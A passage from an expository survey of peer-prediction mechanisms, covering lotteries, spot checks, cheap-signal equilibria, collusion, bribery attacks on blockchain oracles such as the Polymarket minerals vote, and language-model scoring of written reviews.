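One of their examples is the *peer truth serum*, which scores a match between two raters as 1 divided by the answer's overall frequency. In the running example, a match on "low" scores 2.86 and a match on "high" scores 1.54. An honest rater scores higher on average than a lazy one. But if the shop pays a bonus only for scores above 2, a rater gets it for 16% of products by being honest and for 35% by always saying "low".

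Zhang and colleagues therefore want honesty to give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. They found no existing mechanism that achieves this without strong assumptions. Miller and colleagues' lottery for a fixed prize achieves it if the score sets the chance of winning. Because there is only one prize, every rater wants the highest chance of winning it, whatever she thinks of risk. If Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which runs from −1 to 1, were used as the score, an honest rater would win 54% of the time and a lazy one 50%.

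The lottery adds noise, so its result measures effort less accurately. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a separate lottery for each restores some of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' mechanism, *enforced agreement*, pays for matching answers but fixes in advance how often each answer may appear. If a rater reports "high" for 65 of 100 products and the limit is 50, the mechanism randomly changes 15 of those reports to "low", so she gains nothing by overusing the popular answer. In their simulations with two possible answers, fixing an even split distinguished effort from laziness better than the alternatives in most settings. With three or more answers, the mechanism's guarantee covers only the average score.

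### Similar tasks and consistent strategies

Mechanisms that compare reports across tasks assume that the tasks are alike before anyone looks at them and that each rater treats them all the same way. Under correlated agreement, the shop can ensure the second condition by showing each rater the tasks in a separate random order. Shnayder and colleagues prove that changing strategy from task to task then earns the same, on average, as using one mixed strategy throughout. Their proof does not cover the determinant mechanism, which multiplies results from different tasks.

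*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) examines raters who see the whole batch before they answer, such as a student who has several essays to grade and doesn't want to fail everybody. If the peer treats all tasks alike, honesty is still a best reply, even among strategies that use the whole batch, so it remains an equilibrium, but it is no longer dominant. Suppose Bea reports "high, low, high, low" on four products without examining them. Ann expects to earn nothing if she is honest, but if she sends the same sequence, both determinants are 1 and she earns 1 for certain. Two raters who agree on this sequence each earn 1, while honest raters in the running example earn 0.0064 on average. Showing each rater the products in a separate random order prevents this only if the raters cannot recognise the products and put them back into a common order.

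*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) extends correlated agreement to questions with different distributions of answers, such as questions about different places in a city. The payer must know how the tasks differ and allow for it. For example, half of a shop's products might carry a famous brand. If the shop overlooks this, raters can say "high" about that brand and "low" about the rest. They will agree on every shared product but on only half of the comparisons between different products, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment gives them 0.5 each even if they tried none of the products.

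## Shared irrelevant signals, effort and spot checks

Payments for correlation reward raters for any signal they share, even one the payer doesn't care about. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example in which graders can check an essay's writing quickly or judge its quality with two and a half times the effort. Two graders who check only the writing agree 82% of the time, while two who judge the quality agree 58% of the time. Each verdict is positive for half the essays, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for agreement beyond chance, graders in the first pair earn 0.32 each and those in the second earn 0.08. Writing and quality match in 80% of the essays, so when graders check only the writing, the teacher mainly loses the judgements on good essays that are carelessly written and polished ones with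 little content.

### The cheap-signal argument

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, turned this weakness into a general argument. It has three premises:

1. Raters can observe more than one thing about each item. One is the costly signal that the payer wants, and another is a cheap signal, such as an essay's length.
2. The payer doesn't know how the raters' signals are distributed, and she calculates the payments from their reports alone.
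3. Her payment rule has an equilibrium in which everyone reports the costly signal and another in which everyone reports the cheap one.

The payer then cannot tell which signal she is paying for. For any two signal distributions that her rule can elicit, suppose raters earn at least as much under the first as under the second. The low-effort signal could have the first distribution and the high-effort signal the second. Raters who report the low-effort signal would then earn at least as much and save effort. Even if both signals have the same distribution, all raters are better off with the low-effort one.

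In the running example, suppose that half the products come in red boxes and half in blue, and that the colour has nothing to do with quality. Raters agree to say "high" for red and "low" for blue. The average payments are:

| Payment rule | Honest raters | Raters who report the colour |
|---|---|---|
| **2005 method, logarithmic rule** | −0.63 | −0.55 |
| **Agreement beyond chance** | 0.08 | 0.50 |
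| **Mutual information** | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| **Determinant mechanism** | 0.0064 | 0.25 |

The argument doesn't cover the 2005 method, because its centre knows the prior, but the table shows that it has the same problem.

Higher payments do not help, because they raise the reward for reporting the colour in the same proportion. If the shop multiplies the payments for agreement beyond chance by 12.5, honest raters earn just enough to cover a dollar's worth of effort, while those who report the colour earn $6.25 for no work.

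The argument proves that such low-effort signals can exist for every payment rule of this kind, but not that every set of tasks has one. If the raters' impressions of the low-effort signal matched only 54% of the time, reporting it would earn 0.04. The shop could then make honesty the better choice for everyone by multiplying the payments by more than 25. The danger depends on how easily raters can find something they all see the same way. Gao and colleagues point out that a product's name or description usually works, since raters can use a fixed rule to turn any text into a "high" or "low". Shnayder and colleagues, whose correlated agreement mechanism is among those affected, accept the objection as a limitation of the usual model, in which each rater sees only one signal.

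### Spot checks with and without peer prediction

A spot check compares a report with a trusted answer. Teachers can mark a few essays themselves, and a shop can have an expert test a few products. Gao and colleagues compare two ways to use these checks. In the first, the payer scores the checked reports against the trusted answers and pays a flat fee for the rest. In the second, she scores the rest by peer prediction. They prove that the second needs at least as many checks as the first, even though it uses more information.

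Suppose the expert can tell for certain whether a product is good. The shop pays $50 if a rater's report matches the expert's verdict on a checked product. It deducts $50 if her report on another product matches the verdict on an unrelated one. An honest rater matches the verdict on the same product 70% of the time and on an unrelated product 50% of the time, so a check is worth $10 to her on average. A check is worth nothing to a rater who reports the colour. If trying the product costs a dollar's worth of effort and the shop checks a share $p$ of the reports, she prefers to be honest when

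$$10p - 1 \ge 0,$$

so the shop has to check 10%. Her peers' reports don't affect her pay, which makes honesty a dominant strategy.

Now let the shop pay for the unchecked reports by agreement beyond chance, also with $50 at stake. These reports earn honest raters $4 on average and raters who report the colour $25. Honesty is the better of the two equilibria only if

$$10p + 4(1-p) - 1 \ge 25(1-p),$$

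which requires the shop to check about 71% of the reports. It would have to check 74% to stop the colour from being an equilibrium at all. If the stakes for unchecked reports fall to $12.50, 41% is enough, and the figure approaches 10% as those stakes approach zero. The peer payments only make the shop's task harder, because a check has to draw each rater away from what the whole group gains by using the colour.

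The general proof requires that the equilibrium in which raters report the low-effort signal pay more than honest reporting when effort is free and the payer checks nothing. Gao and colleagues show that this holds for all the mechanisms they found that need no prior and work with as few as three raters, if the low-effort signal is evenly distributed and mechanisms that ask for predictions use a symmetric scoring rule.

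Their result also depends on requiring honesty to pay at least as well as every other equilibrium. A shop that only wants honesty to be an equilibrium can use peer payments with $12.50 at stake and check nothing. They also count only the checks and ignore the size of the payments, which makes sense for grades or points but less so for money. With $500 at stake, the shop could meet their requirement by checking 1% of the reports, but a rater could lose $500 through one unlucky match.

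Lehmann observes that any chance of a check makes honesty a dominant strategy under a proper scoring rule. This holds for someone who already has the information. If she must first work to get it, the chance of a check has to be large enough to make the effort worthwhile, as with the 10% above.

### Paying for each level of effort

Kong and Schoenebeck answer the objection by asking graders for the low-effort signals as well and paying separately for what each further level of effort adds. They assume that a grader who has judged an essay's quality also knows what a quicker grader would have seen. In their example, a careful grader needs 1 unit of effort to judge an essay's length, 2 to judge its writing and 5 to judge its quality.

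Plain mutual information is almost the same at the last two levels. If the other graders report all three signals, a grader who stops at the writing shares 0.9190 nats with a peer, and one who goes on to the quality shares 0.9305. To make the extra 0.0115 nats worth three more units of effort, the teacher would have to pay about 261 units per nat, which comes to about 243 units for each careful grader.

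Kong and Schoenebeck instead pay

$$\alpha_l\, I(\text{hers};\, \text{length}) + \alpha_w\, I(\text{hers};\, \text{writing} \mid \text{length}) + \alpha_q\, I(\text{hers};\, \text{quality} \mid \text{length, writing}),$$

where "hers" is everything the grader reports, the other signals are a peer's, and $I$ is mutual information. The last term measures how much her reports reveal about the peer's view of the quality that the peer's other two answers do not. A grader who judged the quality scores 0.0115 on this term, and one who stopped at the writing scores 0.0041. The cheapest rates that work are almost zero for length, 0.56 for writing and 424 for quality. A careful grader then earns 5 units, which just covers her effort, and would lose by stopping earlier.

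The other eight graders in the example need twice as much effort to judge the writing and the quality, so they do best by doing nothing. The scheme needs only two careful graders, who can be scored against each other, and costs 10 units in total.

However, the formula relies on graders to report the low-effort signals that it filters out. If they all leave the first two answers blank and enter the length as their verdict on quality, the formula has nothing to filter out, and each grader earns $424 \times 0.693 \approx 294$ units. The teacher can prevent this by measuring the length herself.

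### Conditioning on the cheap signal

A shop that records the colour of every box can measure agreement by chance on different products *in boxes of the same colour*, and compare it with agreement on the same product. Raters who report the colour agree in both cases and earn nothing, while honest raters still earn 0.08.

The record has to be accurate. If it is wrong for 10% of products, two products recorded as the same colour really have the same colour only 82% of the time. Raters who report the true colour then earn $1 - 0.82 = 0.18$, more than twice the 0.08 that honest raters earn. The record must be right for about 96% of products to bring their payment below 0.08. It also has to cover the signal raters are using, and they can switch from the colour to the first letter of the product's name.

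*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to workers who copy their labels from a language model. The payer has a model label the same items and uses its labels as the record. Honesty is guaranteed to pay at least about as well as any use of the model only if the payer's labels account for nearly all the correlation between different workers' copies. The payer's labels did not meet this condition in tests with five models, and some correlation remained even when the payer and the workers used the same model.

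A weaker condition did hold when the payer used the same model as the workers who cheated. After conditioning on the model's labels, two people's answers were more closely related to each other than one person's answers were to a second set of labels from the model. This is enough to discourage workers who copy or guess on some items and answer the rest honestly. It does not protect against workers who do the task and then mix their own answer with the model's.

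The researchers then replaced some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, and others guessed or favoured the most common label. In a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot answers, a genuine worker outscored a cheat 85% of the time with conditioning and 70% of the time under ordinary correlated agreement. In the worst tenth of the simulations, the rates were at most 77% with conditioning and 43% without it. For labels of toxic comments, conditioning raised the rate only from 89% to 91%. GPT-4 was the strongest model in these tests, and a newer one whose labels are closer to people's would leave less for the payer to reward.

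### A few trusted answers

Trusted answers can also support peer prediction when they cover only a small share of the reports. Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed arranging students in a tree. Teaching assistants check the students at the top, the grades those students give are used to check the next layer, and so on. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does every layer below, and honesty is the only equilibrium. Gao and colleagues note that each student has to know which layer she is in.

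Experienced forecasters can take the place of teaching assistants. In a 2021 experiment that Lehmann describes, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. They paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting what a panel of "superforecasters" would say. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. Both incentives made forecasts significantly more accurate, with no significant difference between them. People paid to predict the panel's answers spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy. But they could expect the panel to know the subject better than they did, which isn't true of ordinary peers.

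### Effort under noisy scores

A reporter usually chooses how hard to work, not just whether to work at all. Her score also depends on luck, which can hide the effect of extra effort. *Sensitivity* compares the two. If $S(e)$ is her score when she makes effort $e$ and the others hold theirs fixed, it is

$$\delta(e) = \frac{\frac{d}{de}\,\mathbb{E}[S(e)]}{\operatorname{sd}(S(e))},$$

the rate at which effort raises her average score, divided by the standard deviation of the score.

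In the running example, let $e$ be the share of products that a rater tries, and suppose she guesses her ratings of the rest in the usual proportions. Raising $e$ from 0 to 1 increases her rate of agreement with an honest peer by 0.08 and with the expert by 0.20. After allowing for chance variation, comparing 50 of her ratings with a peer's is about as sensitive to her effort as having the expert check seven of them.

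In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this kind of comparison to rate mechanisms, and dispute the claim in Gao and colleagues' subtitle that peer prediction "makes things worse". They simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 of 500 tasks, with four possible labels and accuracy rates taken from real crowd workers. When everyone made 60% of full effort, correlated agreement motivated workers slightly less well than spot-checking half the tasks, while paying for plain agreement motivated them better than spot-checking 60% of them.

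But the simulated workers always reported what they saw and had no cheap signal to share. This helps explain why plain agreement did so well, even though it rewards raters in the running example for hiding complaints. Xu and colleagues measure what it costs to keep people working when everyone else already works and reports honestly, while Gao and colleagues ask what it takes to make honest work by everyone more attractive than any other situation. Peer prediction can do well on the first question even when it does badly on the second.

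Sensitivity also determines how much the payer has to spend. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, wanted payments that are never negative, cost little, and reward both effort and honesty. They rank workers by score and pay fixed prizes by rank. In their simulations based on real data, these tournaments greatly reduced the cost of eliciting effort.

Xu and colleagues give an example with two workers and one prize. A worker who makes effort $e$ bears a cost of $e^2$. The quality of her work varies around $e$ with variance 1, and her score varies around the quality with variance $\sigma^2$. If both make effort $\xi$, a little more effort raises a worker's chance of winning at the rate $1/\left(2\sqrt{\pi(\sigma^2+1)}\right)$ and her cost at the rate $2\xi$. The prize that balances the two is

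$$4\xi\sqrt{\pi(\sigma^2+1)}.$$

For an effort of 0.5, the prize is 3.54 if the score measures quality exactly and 7.09 if $\sigma^2 = 3$. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) uses a similar condition for two reviewers of the same item. High effort is worthwhile if the prize times the increase in the chance of winning is at least the cost of the effort.

Paying bonuses for scores above a threshold can also reduce the cost of getting workers to make an effort, provided the bonuses don't reward laziness. The lottery described earlier prevents that, but it makes the score for plain agreement on 100 questions ten times less sensitive. Zhang and colleagues designed enforced agreement to avoid this loss. They tested it with 50 simulated workers, who each answered 50 of 500 yes-or-no questions, and set the threshold so that about a quarter of the workers would earn the bonus. Enforced agreement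 with this bonus achieved each of four target levels of effort for less money than any of the mechanisms with payments proportional to the score, and it saved more when the target was higher.

### Whether scores rank reporters fairly

A mechanism can reward careful work on average and still treat individuals unfairly. A student who deserves a B for her grading can reasonably object to a lottery between an A and an F, whatever its average. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) therefore ask how closely payments follow the quality of each person's reports.

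They simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10, and compared the students' payments with the accuracy of their grades. They repeated the test with 10,857 real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. In both cases, a simple rule that penalises graders for their distance from the average grade was among the best at ranking graders by accuracy. Most peer-prediction mechanisms did much worse. These mechanisms need more data than a class provides, and their payments vary widely. The determinant mechanism would have paid everyone zero, because with eleven possible grades it needs two graders to have marked at least 22 of the same submissions.

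The simple rule ranks honest graders well but is easy to exploit. In simulated classes of 100, a student could rise in the ranking by reporting a grade halfway between her honest grade and seven, the usual grade. Giving everyone a ten also worked well once most of the other students did the same.

The best compromise came from adding a statistical model of grading that estimates how generous and how reliable each student is. When payments were based on this model and Shannon mutual information, none of the dishonest strategies that Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated noticeably improved a student's average rank, and the payments still ranked students fairly well. The simulations did not let students coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe, such as the number of typos.

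In Xu and colleagues' two-worker example, the correlation between a worker's quality and her score, which measures fairness, equals the score's sensitivity to effort, which measures motivation. Both are $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}$, so halving the correlation doubles the prize needed for the same effort. They also prove that the two measures rise and fall together in large groups if quality and scores are normally distributed, so a payer who makes scores fairer can also pay less for the same effort.

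## Collusion among reporters

*Collusion* requires a link between reporters. They may tell one another what they saw or what they will say, they may share their payments, or one person may report through several accounts. The uninformative equilibria described earlier need no such link, since raters who have never met can all say "high" because each expects the others to. Colluders can also carry out plans that are not equilibria, because those who gain can compensate those who lose.

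Peer prediction gives raters a reason to collude because each payment is a bet on another rater's report, and raters can tell each other what they will report. Under the scaled logarithmic payments from the running example, an honest rater earns $1 on average. If Bea is honest and tells Ann her report in advance, Ann does best by copying it, and she earns $6.91 on average without trying the product.

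No payment rule can fully prevent collusion. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) gives a short proof. Suppose Ann learns what everyone else will report before she reports. Her payment then depends only on her own report, so the best report is the same whether she saw "high" or "low". At most, the payer can make her indifferent between the two. Honesty can therefore be strictly best only for someone who is still uncertain about her peers' reports.

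### The early defences

Miller and colleagues suggested three protections: a balanced budget, peers drawn at random after everyone has reported, and audits. With a balanced budget, the raters as a group can't gain by colluding, but Miller and colleagues were unsure whether some raters could gain at the expense of the rest.

Two raters in the running example can profit by colluding. In the ring described earlier, each rater funds her peer's score, and Ann's peer is Bea, Bea's is Cat and Cat's is Ann. Suppose Cat reports honestly, while Ann always says "low" and Bea always says "high". Ann's reports lower Cat's score, so Bea has less to fund. On average Bea gains 0.42 and Ann gains 0.03, all of it from Cat. This is not an equilibrium, because Ann could gain another 0.28 by switching to "high". The collusion still works if Ann keeps her word, if Bea pays her, or if one person owns both accounts.

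Even if the centre draws the order of the ring at random after the reports are in, Ann and Bea can both say "low" and still take 0.31 from Cat. With ten raters, this plan gains them almost nothing, because they are rarely close enough in the ring. A random draw is therefore a good defence against two colluding raters in a large group.

It is a weaker defence against duplicate accounts when the shop pays out of its own funds. Under the scaled payments, someone who owns a tenth of the accounts and reports "high" from all of them, without trying anything, earns about $1.31 per report, or $6.57 if she owns half. An honest rater earns $1 per report, which only covers her effort.

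Miller and colleagues propose that the centre conduct audits by looking for suspicious patterns and then sending in an outside expert. They compare this to a university provost who normally accepts departments' promotion decisions but examines the files when a department's pattern looks odd. Accounts that say "low" about everything would stand out. Colluders who imitate the usual mix of agreement and disagreement would be harder to find, though they would gain little beyond the effort they save. A supplier who wants praise for a single product leaves very little data for detecting a pattern.

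Prelec's truth serum gives a score of zero to an answer that everybody gives and predicts. This protects against collusion by the whole group, but not by part of it. Suppose the supplier of a bad product controls a third of the accounts in a large survey, and the honest customers don't expect this. His accounts all say "high" and correctly predict the resulting share. "High" then makes up 63% of the answers, against an average prediction of 62%, and scores +0.03, while honest complaints score −0.01.

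A tenth of the accounts is enough if they also predict that only 1% of people will say "high", the lowest prediction Schoenegger and Verheyen accepted. "High" then scores +0.22 and "low" +0.18. The false predictions lower each account's score by about 1.6 points when $\alpha = 1$, so this makes sense only if the researcher has chosen a much smaller $\alpha$ or the supplier cares more about the rating than the payment.

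### Payments designed against a coalition

Jurca and Faltings classify coalitions by whether everyone belongs, whether members can follow different strategies, and whether they can share money. They assume that anyone outside the coalition is honest. Their results for two possible signals are:

| | Same strategy, no shared money | Different strategies, no shared money | Different strategies, shared money |
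|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone colludes** | Honesty can be the only equilibrium of this kind | Other equilibria always exist, but need not be better for everyone | No defence possible |
| **Some collude** | A defence existed in all their simulations | Honesty can be each colluder's best strategy, up to a limit | The coalition's total can be highest when it is honest |

The first two columns assume that colluders agree on their plan before they see the product. No defence is possible in the top-right case because the coalition sends whatever reports earn the most and splits the money.

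For a partial coalition, Jurca and Faltings again look for the cheapest payments that satisfy a set of inequalities. Let $d_k$ be how much more "high" pays than "low" when $k$ of the other raters say "high". Suppose that $n$ of the honest raters and $c$ of Ann's fellow colluders say "high". If a lie should cost her at least a dollar, the payments must satisfy

$$\sum_n P(n \mid \text{high})\, d_{n+c} \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_n P(n \mid \text{low})\, d_{n+c} \le -1$$

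for every possible $c$. Ann then does best by being honest whatever the other colluders report, so a plan to lie falls apart.

These inequalities have no solution if more than half of the raters collude. Ann's fellow colluders are then at least as numerous as the honest raters, so they can imitate a second honest group of the same size. Suppose they draw their reports from the distribution that such a group's reports would have if Ann had seen the opposite signal. The total number of "high" reports is then the sum of one draw based on "high" and one based on "low", so its distribution is the same whichever signal Ann saw. The inequalities would therefore require the average of $d$ to be both at least 1 and at most −1.

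Jurca and Faltings used 5,000 randomly generated problems to test how close payments can get to this limit. With up to 25 raters, more than 96% of the problems had payments that withstood a coalition of half the group. Resisting collusion cost almost nothing when less than a third of the raters colluded, but the cost rose steeply after that, so Jurca and Faltings regard a third as the practical limit. In their example of four customers reviewing a plumber, payments that withstand two colluders average $1.25 per honest report, compared with $1.15 for the cheapest payments that ignore collusion.

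### One person with several accounts

The owner of several accounts cares only about their total earnings. The payer can therefore accept some dishonest reports as long as the number of "high" reports is right. This weaker aim allows payments to handle much larger coalitions. Jurca and Faltings prove that suitable payments exist even if one person controls all but one of the reports, provided the remaining report is honest.

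The payer in effect treats the owner's reports as a forecast of the honest one. Suppose Ann has two accounts and has tried the product twice, and Cat is the third rater. Ann expects Cat to say "high" with probability 0.48 if she saw "low" twice, 0.59 if she saw one of each, and 0.76 if she saw "high" twice. These payments separate the three cases, although the shop doesn't know which two accounts are Ann's:

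| "High" reports among the other two | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Account says "low"** | $8.73 | 0 | $8.64 |
| **Account says "high"** | $7.64 | 0 | $6.17 |

If Ann saw "low" twice, she expects to earn $9.12 in total by reporting that, $8.12 by reporting one of each and $5.89 by reporting "high" twice. In the other two cases, she also expects to earn about a dollar more from the truth than from the next-best report.

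However, the payments work only against the coalition the shop designed them for. "Low" never pays less than "high" in this table, so Cat has no reason to be honest. If she saw "high", she expects $4.26 from saying so and $5.73 from saying "low". The payments also fail if Ann has two accounts but has tried the product only once, surely the more common kind of fraud. If she saw "low", she does slightly better by reporting one "high" and one "low". Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that payments designed for a large coalition may fail against a smaller one but expect them to work for practical purposes, which this example gives reason to doubt.

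The payments can also become absurdly large. With six reports on the plumber, the largest payment needed is about $46 against someone who owns three accounts and $5,569 against someone who owns five.

### A bribe that costs nothing

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central operator. A program on a blockchain can hold the stakes of a bet and pay the winner, but it can't look up the result, so a service called an *oracle* has to supply it. Some oracles let strangers settle questions of fact by vote and pay those who vote with the majority. SchellingCoin, an early design, relied on voters to tell the truth because they expected everyone else to.

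Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe that breaks this design, and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose the true answer is "no", and voters in the majority earn $P$. The attacker promises to pay anyone who votes "yes" slightly more than $P$, but only if "no" wins:

| | Majority votes "no" | Majority votes "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote "no"** | $P$ | 0 |
| **Vote "yes", without the bribe** | 0 | $P$ |
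| **Vote "yes", with the bribe** | $P + \varepsilon$ | $P$ |

The bribe makes "yes" pay more whatever the other voters do. If all the voters follow their financial interest, "yes" wins and the attacker owes nothing. The voters don't have to communicate, trust one another, or expect the attack to succeed.

*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes paid for behaving as instructed from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. The second kind is worth nothing to a voter who expects the attack to fail. Miller's bribe pays only if the attack fails, so it insures her against that outcome.

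The same bribe works against the 2005 peer-prediction method. Under the scaled logarithmic payments, a rater who saw "low" loses about $19.75 by saying "high" if her peer says "low", but gains if her peer says "high". If a supplier promises $20 to every rater who says "high" when her peer says "low", then "high" becomes her best report whatever her peer says. If all the raters accept and say "high", the supplier pays nothing, because no rater has a peer who said "low".

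The attacker's promise has to be credible. He can stake his reputation, use a trusted intermediary or write the promise into a program that pays automatically. In a study of bribes to the people who maintain a blockchain, Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) note that a program can often verify from digital signatures that the bribed person did as asked. Neither side then has to trust the other. A secret ballot would make it harder to prove that the person complied.

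Buterin considers several repairs:

- **Judging each round in the next one.** Only voters whom the next round finds to have been right get paid, so the attacker has to corrupt all later rounds too. But if he openly buys one distant round, voters in all the earlier rounds expect that result and have reason to go along with it.
- **Deposits.** Voters put down a large sum, and the minority loses more of it the closer the vote is. The bribe must then exceed the deposit, so the attacker has to show that he could afford to lose a great deal of money.
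- **Coordinated resistance.** Just over half of the voters vote for the truth, and the rest vote with the attacker and collect the bribe. But each voter earns more by joining the second group, so the plan unravels.

Deposits are the most useful of these, though they only raise the price of an attack. An oracle can also pay voters in a token that would lose value if the oracle became known as corrupt. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the oracle service UMA as an example. A voter with few tokens still has little reason to refuse a bribe, because her own vote hardly affects the token's value.

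### The Ukrainian minerals vote

UMA settles disputed questions for Polymarket, a platform where people bet on news events. Someone proposes an outcome, and anyone can challenge it within two hours by posting a bond (Fortune, 2024). If someone challenges it, holders of UMA's token can vote on the final result.

In March 2025, about $7 million depended on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025) reported that the market's estimate for "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. The question was settled as "yes" although Ukraine had not officially agreed. Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented", and a "whale", a holder of many tokens, was suspected of swinging the vote that settled the question.

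Cointelegraph's report, *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet*, includes a rival account from a pseudonymous user, Tenadome, who wrote that there had been no attacker. Tenadome said that the large holders who vote in every dispute had ignored a clarification of the question because they wanted their rewards and feared the penalty for voting with the minority. Polymarket's moderators refused to give refunds.

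The result alone is consistent with both accounts. The first describes collusion or its equivalent, with one person casting many votes, while Tenadome's describes something closer to an uninformative equilibrium, in which voters voted with the majority they expected.

Such disputes have continued. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes one over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. That dispute arose from the wording of the question, which no payment to voters can fix. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling questions is open to manipulation.

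### When colluders send most of the reports

*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) observes that systems of this kind can withstand attackers up to a certain size but remain exploitable by larger ones. For ratings, this can be seen by comparing two cases with ten raters each. In the first, the product is bad, and four raters honestly report their own signals while six colluders send the reports expected for a good product. In the second, the product is good, and six raters are honest while four colluders send the reports expected for a bad one. Both cases can produce the same reports, so a mechanism that uses only the reports cannot tell them apart.

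The payer receives the same pattern of reports whether the group of six is honest or lying, so any formula that uses only these reports pays the group the same on average. A formula that rewards an honest majority over a lying minority must therefore also reward a lying majority over an honest minority. This holds whether the liars are people, duplicate accounts or language models.

The payments Jurca and Faltings designed to deter an owner of nearly all the accounts do not contradict this. They require the payer to know in advance that the one remaining report is honest and that the owner wants only the money the payer offers. A supplier who gains more from a false rating than the payer can take away will still lie. The payer then needs information from outside the reports, such as a trusted answer or proof that each account belongs to a different person.

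## Scoring written reports with language models

The mechanisms described so far need a short list of possible answers. A shop can fill in a table for "high" and "low", or even for one to five stars if it has ten products, but no table has a row for every review a customer might write. Payers therefore had to score the rating and ignore the text, although an editor often learns more from a reviewer's arguments than from her score.

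In 2024, researchers began using language models for the missing calculation. A language model assigns a probability to any text, given the text before it. A payer can enter Ann's review and get the probability of Bea's, which the 2005 method had to calculate from a known prior. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* to build what they believe are the first peer-prediction mechanisms for written reports.

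### Predicting one review from another

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on everything before it. Let $x$ be Ann's review and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of Bea's. The probability of Bea's whole review is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}),$$

and Ann's score is its logarithm. Lu and colleagues call this the *generative peer prediction mechanism*. It is the 2005 method with the logarithmic rule, except that the forecast comes from a language model. If Ann writes that a proof has a gap, the model should give more probability to a review in which Bea doubts the theorem.

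The payer needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Lu and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They also tested an alternative method for models that return only text. GPT-4 splits Bea's review into separate judgements and rates how strongly Ann's review contradicts or supports each one, from −3 to 3. Ann's score is the sum of these ratings. This version did less well on conference reviews.

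Two reviews of the same paper have a lot in common even if neither reviewer thought about the paper, because both summarise it and use its vocabulary. Lu and colleagues therefore have a model remove the summaries and rewrite both reviews in a standard style before scoring them.

A lazy reviewer can still write something plausible from the abstract. A second version of the mechanism therefore gives the model a synopsis, such as the abstract, along with Ann's review. Points the model could already predict from the abstract then add nothing to her score. A reviewer who knows only the abstract can expect to score no higher than one who submits a blank review. This method applies conditioning on a low-effort signal to text, and the payer doesn't have to ask reviewers for the signal because she already has the abstract.

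### How accurate the model has to be

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of Bea's review and the model's forecast of it, over everything Ann might honestly report. Suppose Bea is careful and honest. Under the logarithmic rule, no forecast has a higher expected score than Ann's true belief, and an honest review produces a forecast whose expected score is within $\varepsilon$ of that maximum. Ann therefore can't raise her expected score by more than $\varepsilon$ by lying. Compared with a careful, honest review, a blank one lowers her expected score by at least $I - \varepsilon$, where $I$ is the mutual information between her careful review and Bea's.

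In the running example, suppose customers write sentences that reveal only whether they saw "high" or "low". The mutual information is then 0.015, so the shop has to multiply the scores by about 66 to cover a dollar of effort. If the model's error is also 0.015, the guarantee does not rule out a customer coming out a dollar ahead by submitting a blank review. Higher payments don't help, because they magnify the error too.

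An inaccurate model can also bring back the incentive to hide complaints. A customer who saw "low" gives her peer a 54% chance of being satisfied. Suppose the model overweights complaints and forecasts only a 30% chance after reading hers. She then expects a score of −0.81 if she complains and −0.76 if she writes praise, so she writes praise.

The mechanism shares the uninformative equilibria of the 2005 method, and scoring text adds another. Every token in Bea's review that the model can't predict with certainty lowers Ann's score. If both write only "Good product", the model has little left to predict, and both can earn more than two careful reviewers. Ann can't shorten Bea's review, so this gives her no reason to shorten her own, but it gives the group a reason to agree on very short reviews. Lu and colleagues prove only that honesty is an approximate equilibrium, and they do not test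 malicious or more sophisticated strategies.

### Tests on restaurant and conference reviews

Lu and colleagues used 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants and 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2020, before reviewers had capable language models. They scored a review against another review of the same item, then scored a worse replacement against that same review. The replacement was either a review of a different item or the original with every other sentence or judgement removed. The average score fell in every test, although in some Yelp tests the replacement scored higher than the original almost half the time.

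They then replaced human conference reviews with reviews that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written from the full paper. The table gives the average drop in score over 500 comparisons, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the abstract** | 10.0 (19.3) | 2.9 (20.5) |
| **With the abstract** | 9.2 (14.2) | 5.4 (14.7) |

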